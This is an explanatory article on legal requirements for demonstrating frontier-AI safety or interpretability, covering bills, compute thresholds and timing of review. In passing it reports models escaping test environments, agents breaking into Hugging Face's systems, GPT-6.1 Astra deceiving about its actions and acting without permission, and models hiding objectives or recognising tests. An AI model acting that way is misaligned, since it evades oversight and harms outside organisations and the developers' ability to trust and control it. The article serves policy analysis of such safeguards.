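# Legal requirements to demonstrate interpretability or safety before AI training or deployment

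## What it means to require a showing of safety or interpretability in advance

AI companies can generally train, use and sell a model without permission, and answer for any harm afterwards. Some bills and proposals would instead impose a duty to demonstrate on developers of the most powerful systems. The law would forbid a developer from taking the next step with a model until it showed that the model is safe enough, or that people understand it well enough. Lawmakers aim this duty at frontier models, which are general-purpose models among the most capable of their time. Statutes usually identify them by the computing power used to train them.

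As of December 2026, no federal statute in the United States requires developers to demonstrate that an AI system is safe or interpretable before training or deploying it. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have passed laws on frontier models, but these mostly require developers to assess their own risks and write down their plans. Illinois also requires an outside audit. The difference between these laws and a requirement to demonstrate safety is easy to miss because sponsors and newspapers tend to describe both as safety requirements.

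### From training to release

A frontier model consists largely of weights, the numerical values that determine how a network turns an input into an output. In training, the developer runs large amounts of text and other data through the network and adjusts the weights slightly at each step to improve its predictions. Further rounds train the model to follow instructions, work through long problems and operate software. Employees usually start using the model well before the public can. They test it and may also have it write the company's code or run experiments, which is what "internal use" means in frontier-AI laws. Finally, the developer releases the model, either by offering it through an app or a paid connection while keeping the weights on machines it controls, or by publishing the weights, which it cannot then withdraw.

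The law could require the showing at any of these moments. Release is the obvious choice, but it is also the latest. When members of the House introduced a frontier-AI bill in July 2026, one of them, Erin Houchin, pointed to an advanced system that had just broken out of its developer's testing environment and reached systems it was never supposed to access (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). A rule that applied only at release would not have covered that incident.

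A developer could support a showing with evidence from evaluations or from mechanistic interpretability. An evaluation tests what a model can do or tends to do. Testers might ask it to break into a practice computer network, or give it a task on which cheating would help and watch whether it cheats. Mechanistic interpretability studies the model's internal computations to explain why it produces its outputs. The developer can inspect every weight, but no one wrote the weights by hand, and reading them tells an engineer very little. Researchers therefore look for patterns of activity inside the network that correspond to particular concepts, trace how one pattern gives rise to another, and alter a pattern to see whether the output changes as they predicted. Because this research aims to find the causes of behaviour, it would be especially useful if a model behaved well in an evaluation only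 because it had recognised the test. Evaluations also cover only the situations that somebody thought to test.

### Four duties that look alike

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, creates a duty to disclose. Large developers must publish a safety framework, a written plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk. American frontier-AI bills typically define catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident. The statute doesn't prescribe standards or methods for the plan (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025, *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*), so each company chooses its own and must then follow them. The framework must also explain why the company believes its safeguards are adequate for public release and for extensive internal use, but the law doesn't require an official to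 agree with that explanation.

Illinois's SB 315 adds a requirement that an outside auditor check whether the developer has followed its own plan. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, compares nine frontier-AI frameworks up to June 2026. It finds that California and New York require developers only to disclose whether they used outside reviewers, while Illinois makes the review compulsory. This is a real gain for anyone who doubts that companies keep their promises, but it helps less with doubts about whether the promises are strict enough, because a company with a lax plan can pass the audit if it followed that plan.

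The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, proposed by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would require developers to submit advanced AI systems to testing by the Department of Energy and, on request, hand over code, training data and model weights. Anyone who deployed an advanced system without doing so would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. The bill sets no safety criteria that a system must meet, although Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) reported that it would keep a model off the market until it met them. The department would collect data on how likely the system is to cause various kinds of incident, then give the developer a formal report of the risks. The bill would not stop a company that received an alarming report from releasing the model the next day. The drafters evidently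 intended a passing standard to be designed later, based on the test results, since the Secretary of Energy would have to send Congress a plan within 360 days of enactment that recommends, among other things, certification procedures and licensing requirements.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would impose a duty to meet a standard or obtain approval. Advanced systems would need federal approval before deployment, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* adds that companies would need government authorisation even to develop the models that qualify. Of the four measures, only this one contains a full duty to demonstrate, because a company could not go ahead without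 satisfying somebody outside it.

What developers would have to demonstrate remains open. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page outline from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, leaves the rules and the review process to a new federal agency and would pause advanced development until both exist. The bill also permanently bans superintelligence, which is not a requirement to demonstrate anything, since no evidence could lift the ban. The sponsors' own materials define superintelligence differently. The outline includes any system that can match or exceed human performance across a broad range of tasks. The sponsors' announcement, which the Orlando Advocate reprinted as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, refers to AI that exceeds human performance across most domains. A model that only matches human performance would be banned under the outline's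 definition but might be able to apply for approval under the announcement's.

### Two legal meanings of interpretability

Existing laws that use the language of explanation mostly deal with what a person is entitled to know about a decision, though they can be mistaken for interpretability requirements of the kind discussed here.

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to decisions that rest solely on automated processing and significantly affect them. When the exception for contract or consent allows such a decision, they can ask for a human to intervene and can contest the result. Article 86 of the EU AI Act lets people affected by a decision made using certain high-risk systems ask the deployer, such as a bank or an employer, to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Article 13 of the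 same Act requires developers to make high-risk systems transparent enough for deployers to interpret the output and use it properly.

None of this requires explaining what happens inside a neural network. A bank could meet its duty to a rejected applicant by telling her that short employment and two missed payments weighed most heavily, even if nobody at the bank or the developer could say how the network had combined those facts. Conversely, complete access to the mechanism can fail to explain a decision to the person affected. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on the case of an Austrian customer whom a mobile-phone company had turned down after an automated credit check. The court held that she was entitled to an intelligible account of how the procedure had used her data, and that handing over a complex formula would not be enough.

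The other meaning, which matters for frontier models, is understanding a model's internals well enough to vouch for how it will behave. This showing is made to a regulator or an independent expert and concerns everything the model might do, including in situations that have not yet come up. CSIS found four obligations common to the frameworks it compared: having a safety framework, publishing it, assessing risks and mitigating them. Understanding the model's internals is not among them. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommends investing in interpretability research but does not make interpretability a condition for developers.

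The Hawley-Blumenthal bill comes closer than most to requiring interpretability, though it does not use the word. It would have the Department of Energy study the likelihood of several kinds of incident, including "scheming behavior", which it defines as deceiving human designers or operators, including by hiding true capabilities and objectives. A model's answers alone may never show whether it has a concealed objective, but the power to demand its weights would at least give examiners material to investigate further. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, a group that favours compulsory audits, told the Associated Press for *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) that with recent models "it's getting harder to understand why they're doing what they're doing." A bill that required models to be "interpretable" without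 specifying to whom, or for what purpose, would encourage developers to choose whichever meaning was easier to satisfy.

### How the idea has fared since 2023

Proposals to require approval came early. In May 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, urged a Senate subcommittee to consider an agency that would license the most capable models, and that September Senators Hawley and Blumenthal published a legislative framework centred on licensing. Two years later the same senators introduced the testing bill, which does not require a licence, and this suggests that licensing had lost much of its support in Washington.

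The California legislature passed a bill of this kind, SB 1047, in 2024. It would have imposed duties starting before training and barred the release of a model that carried an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. Singer and Phillips-Robins recount that critics had attacked its new liability for harms, its rule that developers build in a means of shutting models down, and the identity checks it required of cloud-computing companies. In his veto message, Newsom objected that the bill sorted models by size and cost and took too little account of whether they were used in high-risk settings. He commissioned an expert report, which appeared in June 2025 and strongly emphasized transparency, and SB 53 followed.

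Audit requirements have been harder to pass than disclosure requirements. Legislators added a third-party audit to SB 53 in July 2025 and removed it before the final vote. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, known as RAISE, began with a similar clause and lost it amid what CSIS calls fierce opposition. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the reduced text in December 2025, and it takes effect in January 2027. Illinois then revived the audit requirement in 2026. CSIS concludes that the heaviest proposals have failed, while those that mirror what companies already do have become law. That seems right as a description of the politics, but it is not evidence that a stricter duty would be unworkable, because no state has tried one.

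The EU gives the regulator more power. Since August 2025, its AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk to evaluate the models, assess and mitigate those risks, and report serious incidents. The European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties in August 2026. It can now demand documents, evaluate a model itself, impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Developers still decide for themselves whether to put a model on the market, without waiting for the Commission's approval, but the Commission can overrule them later.

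### The position in December 2026

For a few weeks in the spring of 2026, the White House considered something close to a requirement that developers demonstrate safety before release. Anthropic had restricted access to a model called Mythos, which could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own. Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, then described a possible executive order under which future models with significant security implications would be released only "after they've been proven safe". CSIS reports that the order issued in June set up a voluntary scheme in which participating companies give the government access to models before release. The accord President Trump signed with the heads of the leading AI companies in September is also voluntary. It relies mainly on internal and external auditors, and the Associated Press notes that Trump has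 encouraged the industry to police itself.

Congress has not filled the gap. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reports that talks between Senators Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar on a bipartisan safety bill were at a standstill by 29 September, with no committee action possible before the November election. The Sanders-Casar bill remains in committee.

The main House bill is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, which Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced on 23 July 2026. The tracking service LegiScan, on its page *FRONTIER Act* (2026), lists it as pending before the Energy and Commerce Committee. Some summaries get its origins wrong, such as the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), which dates its introduction to June. Only a discussion draft existed then, the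 *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. The July bill turns one part of that larger draft into legislation, as the Washington Examiner explained in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. Claims about the FRONTIER Act that rely on the June text may be wrong because the two texts differ. For example, the draft's section protecting whistleblowers is not in the bill as introduced.

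The bill combines several of the duties above. Large developers would publish a safety framework and undergo a yearly audit of their compliance with it. The very largest would also have to retain an independent verification organisation, a private, government-licensed body, to judge whether their safeguards are good enough. This goes further than the audit because the statute, rather than the company's own framework, sets the standard. However, the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes an ongoing assessment and no point at which a developer must wait for the verifier's consent before releasing a model. The bill provides for a halt only through an emergency order from the Commerce Secretary, who would have to justify the order if the developer challenged it, so the burden in that situation would fall on the government.

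According to Politico reporting cited in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Trahan has been revising the July text and may proceed without Obernolte, who has not accepted her changes. The July text would override state laws such as SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 on the matters it covers. Trahan's version would override only state laws that are less strict, and would add disclosure and audit duties for AI systems that help to build their successors.

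From January Democrats will control both chambers, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, by Lau and colleagues' count. Several members want to go further than Trahan. Ro Khanna plans a bill that would prohibit models capable of improving themselves until a set of federal safeguards is in place, according to Crowell & Moring. But 56 senators are four short of the 60 normally needed to end debate, and neither majority is close to the two-thirds needed to override a veto by Trump, who has resisted calls for federal oversight. Any federal law passed in the next two years that requires a showing of safety or interpretability in advance will therefore need Republican votes and very probably Trump's signature.

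## Which models are covered, and when the duty applies

A statute that requires evidence of safety or interpretability has to specify which models it covers and when the developer must have the evidence ready. American legislators have mostly used computing power and money to determine which models are covered, and release as the deadline. Both choices are easy to administer, but they miss some of the models and events that most worry supporters of such a law.

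### Computing power and money

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Outsiders can estimate it, and developers have to plan it in advance because it determines their bill for chips and electricity. A cluster of 100,000 chips that each complete 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second performs 4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second, and would pass the usual American threshold of 10²⁶ operations after about 29 days.

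California's SB 53 applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Its heavier duties, such as publishing a safety framework, apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* estimates that the law covers roughly five to eight companies. The EU AI Act sets a lower threshold of 10²⁵ operations, above which it presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk unless the developer can show that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate models below that threshold.

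The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in the U.S. Congress, uses California's compute threshold and sorts the developers above it into three tiers. Every frontier developer would have to report on new models and serious incidents. Developers in the second and third tiers would also need a safety framework and a yearly compliance audit, and those in the third would also need an independent verification organisation.

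| Law or bill | Status | Training compute | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | In force | Over 10²⁶ operations | Annual revenue over $500 million for the heavier duties |
| EU AI Act | In force | Over 10²⁵ operations (presumption) | None |
| FRONTIER Act, frontier developer | Bill | Over 10²⁶ operations | None |
| FRONTIER Act, large developer | Bill | Over 10²⁶ operations | Over 36 months, revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI spending |
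| FRONTIER Act, very large developer | Bill | Over 10²⁶ operations | Over 36 months, revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending |

A company enters a higher tier of the FRONTIER Act only if it meets both financial tests. A start-up that had raised $20 billion, spent it all on training and sold nothing would stay in the lowest tier and would not have to write a safety framework or undergo an audit, even if its models were as capable as any on the market. SB 53's revenue test has the same effect. Such a company might never release its models and use them only to build better ones, in which case neither a revenue test nor a check at release would cover it.

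Revenue tests are meant to spare small firms. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of the July 2025 draft, proposed a $100 million test for that reason. The draft also listed qualities that the state's attorney general should look for when updating the definition of a covered developer. A developer should ideally be able to tell before training whether the law applies to it, the test should be simple, and outsiders should be able to verify the answer. Compute meets all of these criteria reasonably well. Revenue does too, but it measures commercial success, which has little to do with danger. Brookings also mentions the criticism that companies may arrange to stay just below any sharp threshold.

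The FRONTIER Act counts the operations used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as those in the original training run. (In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and software adjusts its weights to favour the attempts that score well.) Without that rule, a developer could stop just short of 10²⁶ operations, declare the model finished and continue training it as a modification. However, the definition does not mention the operations used to produce training data. Developers can train a small model on the answers of a much larger one, a technique called distillation. The small model gains some of the larger one's ability, but only the operations in its own training count.

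### How compute thresholds age

A threshold fixed in operations also goes out of date as training methods improve. Suppose that better algorithms and data cut the compute needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year. A developer could then match a model that originally took 10²⁶ operations with 3.3 × 10²⁵ after one year, 1.1 × 10²⁵ after two and 3.7 × 10²⁴ after three. Shortly after the second year, a model with the same ability would fall below even the EU's threshold. If compute needs only halved each year, the three-year figure would be 1.25 × 10²⁵, still far below the American threshold.

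Leading developers keep enlarging their training runs, which pushes more models over any fixed threshold. A regulator concerned with a particular dangerous ability, such as being able to help someone build a biological weapon, should lower the threshold as models come to need less computing power to reach that ability. If the aim is to supervise only the few leading developers, the threshold should rise as their training runs grow.

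The FRONTIER Act adopts the first aim. Under section 3(f), a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would set each threshold to cover the models and developers that present catastrophic risk, taking into account advances in algorithmic efficiency. But the same section lets the Under Secretary only raise the thresholds, and the review every two years is limited to whether an increase is warranted. If the Under Secretary found in 2030 that models trained with 4 × 10²⁴ operations had become dangerous, covering them would require a new law from Congress. The EU's Commission, by contrast, can amend its threshold in either direction. The July 2025 draft of SB 53 took a middle course. It would have required the attorney general to alert the legislature if developers well behind the frontier might create substantial catastrophic risk, but would not have let the attorney general extend the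 law to them.

### Definitions by capability

The Sanders-Casar bill avoids the ageing problem because it defines superintelligence by what a system can do. According to the outline from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, the definition covers systems that already match or exceed human performance across many tasks, systems that someone could easily modify to do so, and systems that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, which includes overthrowing the US government. A developer would not escape this definition by using a more efficient training method or by leaving the last stage of training to a customer.

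Nobody can apply the definition in advance, and it is hard to apply even afterwards. Current models surpass most people at programming and mathematics but still fail at other work that people find easy, so a court's answer would depend on which tasks it counted and whether it compared the model with an average person or an expert. The test for disempowerment is even harder to apply, since no examiner could run it directly. These uncertainties matter more than usual because the outline provides for prison terms of up to 20 years for individuals and a "corporate death penalty" for companies.

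OpenAI has proposed a measure between compute and capability. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued in November 2026 that developers should compare models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) reports the company's figures for log-perplexity, or loss, on OpenAI's unpublished code. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 scored about 0.91, and a recent model that began to resolve open mathematics problems scored about 0.76. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability that a model gave to the correct next piece of text rose from about 37 per cent to 40 per cent and then 47 per cent.

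Unlike compute, perplexity would reflect improvements in algorithms. But Pachocki himself listed serious weaknesses. Developers use different test data, and letting a model reason step by step makes it more capable without changing its perplexity. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), which draws on TechCrunch's reporting, adds that outsiders cannot verify OpenAI's figures because they come from its internal code. A statute could use perplexity only if an official body held a common test set and kept it out of all developers' training data.

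For now, compute works better as a first filter than as a measure of danger. A law could use a compute threshold to decide which developers must run tests, and use the test results to decide what else they must do. The threshold would have to be well below the level at which legislators expect danger, and the regulator would need the power to lower it.

### Before training

Once a law covers a model, it must also specify when the developer has to demonstrate safety or interpretability. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by a non-profit that tests frontier models, finds that companies' own policies typically schedule evaluations during training, before deployment and after deployment. The list omits the start of training because there is no model to test yet.

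Developers can forecast a large model's loss from smaller models. Researchers train a series of small models with increasing compute, plot the loss of each, and extend the curve. The curve usually follows a power law, in which the avoidable part of the loss shrinks by a constant proportion each time compute grows tenfold. If that proportion is 11 per cent across several small models, it will probably be close to 11 per cent for the next, larger one. The forecast works because the loss is an average over very many predictions, so improvements and setbacks on particular kinds of text largely cancel out.

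Particular abilities are much harder to forecast. If a task has 20 steps and any error causes failure, a model that gets each step right 80 per cent of the time completes the task about 1 per cent of the time. At 90 per cent per step it succeeds 12 per cent of the time, and at 95 per cent, 36 per cent of the time. Steady improvement in the underlying skill therefore looks like the sudden appearance of the ability, and a small error in forecasting the skill becomes a large error in forecasting the ability. Researchers also don't know how many steps a dangerous task has or which skills it requires.

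Pachocki's figures illustrate the difficulty. OpenAI could place its models precisely on the loss scale, but only after reaching a loss below 0.8 did it learn which abilities came with it, in cybersecurity, mathematics and other fields. It now expects further "transformative capabilities" between about 0.68 and 0.7. That may well be correct, but a regulator could do little with the prediction because it does not identify the capabilities or how dangerous they would be.

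A duty that applies before training has to concern mainly the developer and its precautions. California's SB 1047 was designed this way. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the bill would have required developers to create and implement a comprehensive safety and security protocol, and to build in the means of shutting a model down, before they began training. An inspector could have checked both at that point. The bill would have required an assessment of the model itself later, before release.

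The FRONTIER Act also has a very light requirement that applies before training. A large developer could not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model without a current disclosure statement on file with the Under Secretary. The statement gives the company's name, addresses, principal owners and contacts, and the penalty for not having one is $10,000 a day. This is a registration requirement that a developer could meet without knowing anything about the model it was about to train.

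The pause in the Sanders-Casar bill would go much further. Until the new federal agency had its rules and review process in place, a developer could not get permission even with good evidence, because there would be nobody to judge it. The length of the pause would depend on how quickly Congress funded the agency and the agency wrote its rules, and a later Congress hostile to AI could extend it by withholding the money.

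### Checkpoints during training

During training, the developer regularly saves copies of the model, called checkpoints, and a law could require tests on them at set intervals. If testing had to begin at 10²⁶ operations and recur at every doubling, the developer of a model trained with 10²⁷ operations would test it at 1, 2, 4 and 8 × 10²⁶ operations, and once more at the end of the run, at 10 × 10²⁶. On the cluster of 100,000 chips described earlier, those tests would fall on about days 29, 58, 116, 231 and 289. Doubling spaces the tests evenly on a logarithmic scale of operations, which is the scale that best predicts loss, but each doubling takes longer than the last. Between 4 and 8 × 10²⁶ operations, the model would train for almost four months without a compulsory test.

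The first version of OpenAI's safety policy set a rule of this kind. According to *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the company would test for dangerous capabilities at least every time effective compute doubled. Effective compute is the number of operations adjusted for the efficiency of the training method, which partly addresses the problem of thresholds becoming outdated. Testers would first fine-tune the checkpoint to bring out dangerous abilities. This matters because a half-trained model may know a great deal but still follow instructions poorly, so a simple test would understate what it could soon do.

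*A brief assessment of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* defends such close spacing and prefers it to Anthropic's strategy at the time. It argues that in-context learning, the ability to learn a task from examples in the prompt, had emerged fully over a fivefold increase in compute, so something that changed the risks might conceivably emerge over a threefold increase or less. This extrapolates from a single, harmless ability, but a regulator choosing an interval would have little better evidence.

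The tests need not delay training much. If each took five days and the developer paused the run, the four tests before the end would add 20 days, or about 7 per cent. The developer could also test a saved copy while training continued. The cluster would perform another 1.7 × 10²⁵ operations in those five days, taking it 17 per cent past the first checkpoint but only about 2 per cent past the fourth. A statute could allow this extra training as long as it required the developer to stop when a checkpoint failed. The longer delay comes when a test reveals a problem and the developer has to fix it before going on.

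### The incidents and pauses of 2026

Checkpoint tests are meant to find out what a model will be able to do once people use it, but in 2026 several models caused trouble while their developers were still training or testing them. In July, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that Anthropic and Meta also disclosed incidents in which models reached real organisations during evaluations. In September, an OpenAI agent gained access to a public chatbot during a training task. A rule about release would not have covered these incidents, because the companies were not releasing anything at the time.

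OpenAI responded by slowing development. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, it accepted that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow with their capabilities. It paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, and delayed its largest planned run for longer while it gathered more evidence. After the September incident, it again paused training and evaluation of its most capable models.

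These pauses give some idea of the burden a legal requirement would impose. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the stricter security standards required substantial engineering work and caused significant costs and delays. Monitoring added an estimated 20 per cent to the computing used to run the monitored models. eWeek's account might suggest that it added 20 per cent to the whole cost of development, which would be a larger burden. OpenAI later said that the September pause had come "at a real competitive cost". Anthropic also delayed the initial training of new advanced models by six weeks, but according to InfoCom, it told TechCrunch that the decision was independent of any safety incident.

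Leading developers can evidently tolerate a pause of a few weeks. It is less clear whether they would pause for long enough if their rivals kept going. In each of these cases, the company itself decided when it had done enough to resume.

### OpenAI's conditions for continuing a training run

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, argues that structured safety documentation "should be required before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning training run". Ideally this documentation would amount to a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence, but OpenAI calls that an aspiration and doubts that it can yet match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

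The documentation would cover how the model is trained, contained and monitored. For training, developers would check that their tasks and scoring did not reward cheating. They would also track whether the model recognised when it was being tested, and would set a level of recognition that would block the run, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. Automated graders would not see the model's step-by-step reasoning, since a model that earned higher scores for innocent-looking reasoning might learn to hide what it was doing.

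For containment, the developer would have its own models attack the closed environment and the surrounding infrastructure, and would fix the weaknesses they found. It would also keep records of the agents' activity that nobody could alter. Monitoring would have to catch known kinds of misbehaviour reliably, and staff would have a deadline for responding to each priority alert. If nobody acknowledged an alert in time, the run would pause automatically.

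卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* reports that someone outside the training team would then write a dissent looking for weaknesses in the argument, and the team would have to answer it. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, would review the result, and any one of them could veto the run. If a new problem, such as a security flaw, undermined the argument, the company would activate a plan for pausing every run that relied on that argument.

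Most of this evidence can exist before the model is finished. An inspector can use existing models to test a closed environment, and can check whether an alarm stops a training run. Legislators could therefore use the guidelines to demand more than SB 1047's written protocol without relying on forecasts of particular abilities. However, The Indian Express points out that the guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning, and not to internal or external deployment. They also exclude the first and usually longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text.

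The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, welcomed the list but did not think completing it would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He worried about relying on a list of risks, since it may omit the ones that matter. He also wanted developers to treat an attempted breach as an incident even if a safeguard stopped it or the model abandoned it. That seems a sensible condition for a legal version of the list, because a developer that counted only successful breaches would discard its best warnings.

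OpenAI's sentence doesn't say who should impose the requirement. Days earlier, the company had proposed international technical standards for frontier AI but specified that these were not meant as a system of licensing, compulsory pre-release testing or model approval, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει διεθνή πρότυπα ασφάλειας για τα προηγμένα μοντέλα AI* (2026). By 30 November, it had moved closer to supporting a duty to demonstrate safety. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposes that developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before they pass successive capability thresholds. The first threshold would focus on monitorability, or how well people can detect what a model is doing. Pachocki had similarly suggested a common limit that developers would not cross until their ability to understand and monitor models reached a definite milestone.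 These proposals come closer to an interpretability requirement for training than the bills before Congress do, but neither has an enforcement mechanism. InfoCom notes that OpenAI left the role of governments open.

Outside evaluators are also beginning to see evidence from training. In November OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, four organisations that study or test AI models. Depending on the evaluation, they receive checkpoints, source code and training data. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi reports that Apollo will assess, among other things, whether training gave models an incentive to subvert their developers' controls. Nobody could answer that question from the finished model alone. He also argues that the arrangement falls short of Sam Altman's earlier pledge to give evaluators the same access as employees.

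### Internal use

When employees use a model for real work, they give it longer and messier tasks than its testers did, often with access to the company's own code and systems. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model for long-running tasks, which the company had given to a limited number of staff. The staff saw new kinds of failure that existing tests had not captured, and OpenAI paused access. It then built new evaluations from the failures, improved the model's training and added monitoring before restoring limited use.

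A company may also get most of a model's value at this stage, particularly if the model helps to build its successor. Yet the FRONTIER Act defines "deploy" as making a model available to third parties, so developers would not have to publish the report required on deploying a new model while they used it only internally. Large developers must explain in their safety frameworks how they decide whether to use a model internally, and must normally send the government a summary of the catastrophic risks from internal use every three months. The independent verifier's assessment also covers internal use. None of these provisions requires a developer to get anyone's agreement before its staff start using the model.

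Existing law leaves companies some room to decide how far their duties reach. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to comply with SB 53 and the EU AI Act. Its risk assessments apply to models the company has deployed externally, but to internal models only in some cases, where the concern is that a model might circumvent oversight. An internal model that helped an employee design a weapon would not clearly be covered.

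OpenAI now has a stricter voluntary arrangement, set out in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). It divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a safety review before the model enters the next stage. The early stages rely mostly on containment and monitoring, and the later ones put more weight on the model's alignment, meaning its tendency to act as its developers intend. A statute could copy this structure, but it would need to define training and testing as a separate stage, because an evaluation like the one in July is not a release and, on an ordinary reading, is not internal use either.

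### Release and later changes

A review at release can be useful even after earlier reviews, because by then the developer can have a finished model, full test results and months of experience from its own staff. In September, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests. According to the Wall Street Journal, as quoted by thezvi, the company's head of safety systems said the model was more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had done. The model also went ahead with tasks without asking for permission. A forecast based on compute would not have revealed either fault.

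The right time to require a developer to demonstrate safety may depend on how dangerous the model is. Under OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model with High capability, which could amplify existing routes to severe harm, needs adequate safeguards before deployment. A model with Critical capability, which could open up unprecedented routes to severe harm, also needs them during development. Developers therefore avoid the expense of early controls on less dangerous models, but they still have to test models during training to find out whether the stricter rule applies.

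A model's abilities also continue to change after release. Someone can connect it to new software, let it reason for longer or fine-tune it on specialised data without adding much to the total training compute. The FRONTIER Act would require a new report for a "substantial modification", such as adding a feature, opening the model to fine-tuning or publishing its weights, if the change requires a new assessment of catastrophic risk. This works while the developer controls the model. Once the weights are public, other people can modify it without telling anyone, so the developer would have to show in advance that the model was safe under the modifications people were likely to make. The Sanders-Casar phrase "can easily be modified" addresses the same problem.

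### The case for regulating release or use

Many people who accept that frontier models are dangerous still oppose controls on training. Their best argument is that nobody can say in advance which abilities a run will produce, so an official who had to approve it would be guessing, and might block useful work or allow something dangerous. The International AI Safety Report, which the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes, acknowledges that early measures could be ineffective or unnecessary. It also warns that waiting could leave society unprepared if abilities jump suddenly. Governor Newsom cited the need for an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems when he vetoed SB 1047.

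Supporters of a later check also argue that developers learn most from use. OpenAI said that its experience with its long-running model, whose failures had escaped the tests, reinforced the value of iterative deployment, in which a company releases models gradually and corrects problems as they appear. Requiring the model to pass every existing test before it left the laboratory would not have revealed those failures, because the model would have passed. However, OpenAI found them while only a limited group of its own employees was using the model, and it could withdraw access at once. The episode supports widening access gradually under supervision, which is compatible with a required review before each stage.

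Competition gives legislators another reason for caution. According to the Los Angeles Times, one of the central arguments against sweeping restrictions is that China might continue while the United States slows down. Within the industry, the extra costs fall most heavily on newcomers, who have less money to spend on secure facilities and monitoring. OpenAI complains that it makes costly safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories do the same. This is an argument for a national law, which would at least bind domestic rivals equally.

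The law could also regulate results. Sean Heelan, whom thezvi quotes, objected that OpenAI seemed to treat its training as something that must go ahead, with incidents to be minimised. He would expect a company to train only if it could guarantee not to interfere with public infrastructure or other businesses, and to treat the difficulty of doing so as its own problem. The law could enforce this through damages, without requiring approval for training runs. Thezvi replies that some expected damage is acceptable if it stays well within what the company can pay and the company does pay. If the damage could be catastrophic, a court could not fully compensate the victims afterwards, and a company facing bankruptcy either way would have little more to lose from a larger disaster.

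That is the strongest reason for applying at least part of the duty before training or early in it. The objections about evidence apply mainly to forecasts of what a model will be able to do. They are much weaker against a requirement to show that the training environment is secure, that the monitoring works and that somebody can stop the run, because an inspector can test all of these before the new model exists. The harder requirement, to show that the model itself is safe enough to use, could wait until there is a model to examine.

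## How a statute words the standard a model must meet

A law that requires a developer to show that a model is safe enough has to settle how safe that is, who must prove it, and who supplies the details that the text leaves out. The last two choices can matter as much as the first, though debate tends to focus on the first. For example, a strict standard achieves little if officials must prove a violation and lack the evidence to do so, while a developer that has to satisfy a sceptical regulator can find even a vague standard very demanding.

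The table compares five American texts with the Safety and Security chapter of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. The Code is a voluntary document from July 2025 that developers can follow to show they comply with the AI Act.

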